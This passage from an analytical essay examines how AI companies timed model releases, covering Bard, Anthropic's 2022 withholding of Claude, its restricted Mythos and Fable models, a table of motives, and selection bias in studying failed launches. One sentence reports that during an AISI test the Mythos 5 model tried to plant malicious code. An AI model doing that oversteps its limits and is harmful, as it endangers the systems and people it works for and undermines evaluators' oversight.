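Google had also held back. Its LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow were conversational models, but neither was open to the public as ChatGPT was. Google lost the chance to define the product and then hurried to announce Bard. It could recover more easily than most companies because it had a search engine, a phone operating system and plenty of money. A smaller company that waited as long might have failed, and few people would then cite its delay as an example.

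In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could help attackers find security flaws. The company gave it first to defenders such as Mozilla, whose work tested the model's abilities under realistic conditions. Restricting customers' access didn't make outside evaluations safe, however. During AISI's test, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code.

By November 2026, Anthropic was selling the same underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic loses less revenue by being cautious this way, because it can charge most customers for the model while withholding its most dangerous abilities from them.

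Any loss of users from the restrictions was too small to stop Anthropic's growth. Claude's share of chatbot website visits grew about fivefold between January and October 2026. Anthropic had other Claude models to sell throughout that time, whereas the model it held back in 2022 was its only one. A company with several products can therefore delay its most capable model without losing its customers or their feedback. The benefits of the delay are harder to measure because nobody can count the attacks it may have prevented.

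### What motivated the companies

User feedback appears in most of these cases, but the companies viewed it differently. The table includes motives the companies stated, as well as reported and alleged ones.

| Decision | Fear of a rival | Revenue and investors | Prestige | User data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Reported: Anthropic | No clear evidence | OpenAI played the launch down | Stated: to find and fix flaws |
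| Bing chatbot, 2023 | Stated: Google | A larger share of search would bring more advertising | Making Google "dance" | Stated: to improve the product |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Alleged: Google's event | Alleged: market dominance | Launching a day before Google | Used in training, but already available |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | None named | More daily use would help | No clear evidence | Used in training and in the decision to launch |
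| GPT-5.2, 2025 | Reported: Google, though OpenAI says it didn't set the date | Pressure to pay for large commitments | Reaching the top of LM Arena | Reported: better use of existing signals |
| Holding Claude back, 2022 | Wish to avoid speeding up progress | Gave up early sales | Gave up being first | Gave up early feedback |

Fear of a rival is the best-supported motive for launching early. Reporters or plaintiffs link it to most of the early launches and can often name the rival. The need for revenue is harder to separate from this fear. According to Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, OpenAI needed ChatGPT to stay popular to pay for $1.4 trillion worth of deals. But during the code red it postponed advertising, which would have brought in money sooner. Altman seems to have cared more that winter about keeping users than about earning as much as possible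 from them.

A company that keeps its users also keeps their data, so the same decision can serve both motives. But the cases include no statement by an executive that a company should launch early to collect feedback before a rival could. Companies might avoid writing this down, and the public has seen only parts of a few memos. Still, OpenAI's practices suggest that it didn't need to rush launches to get data. It could test a new version on a small share of ChatGPT's users and learn from the rest through the existing version.

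A newcomer has no existing users to learn from. Among these cases, user data would have mattered most to the release timing of ChatGPT and the Bing chatbot, whose makers said they needed the public's help. Both companies wanted to learn from early users, but neither said it expected this data to lock out competitors.

### Why failures are a biased sample

These cases can't show how often haste does harm, because people investigate launches that go wrong. Suppose companies make 100 releases and hurry 60 of them, and that 10% of the hurried releases and 10% of the others fail seriously. That makes six hurried failures and four unhurried ones. Someone who read only about failures would find that 60% of them were hurried, even though hurrying had no effect on the failure rate.

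If haste doubled the risk of failure from 5% to 10%, six of the eight failures, or 75%, would be hurried launches. To tell whether haste raised the risk, a researcher also needs to know how many successful launches were hurried. GPT-5.2 may be one, but reporters learned of the hurry only because a memo leaked.

Case reports can also be biased toward undercounting the harm from hurried launches, because some of it may never have been discovered or connected to the lack of testing, and confidentiality agreements can keep employees from speaking. OpenAI appears in so many of these cases partly because its products have the most users, which makes it more likely that someone will find a fault and sue. Other developers may have hurried just as much, with fewer people noticing.

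The known cases of delayed release are also a biased sample. Anthropic and Google survived their delays and became large competitors, while a company that waited and failed would attract little attention. A fair comparison would include every major release and judge, before anyone knew the outcome, how rushed each one was, as Hill and Stein did in their study of protein research.
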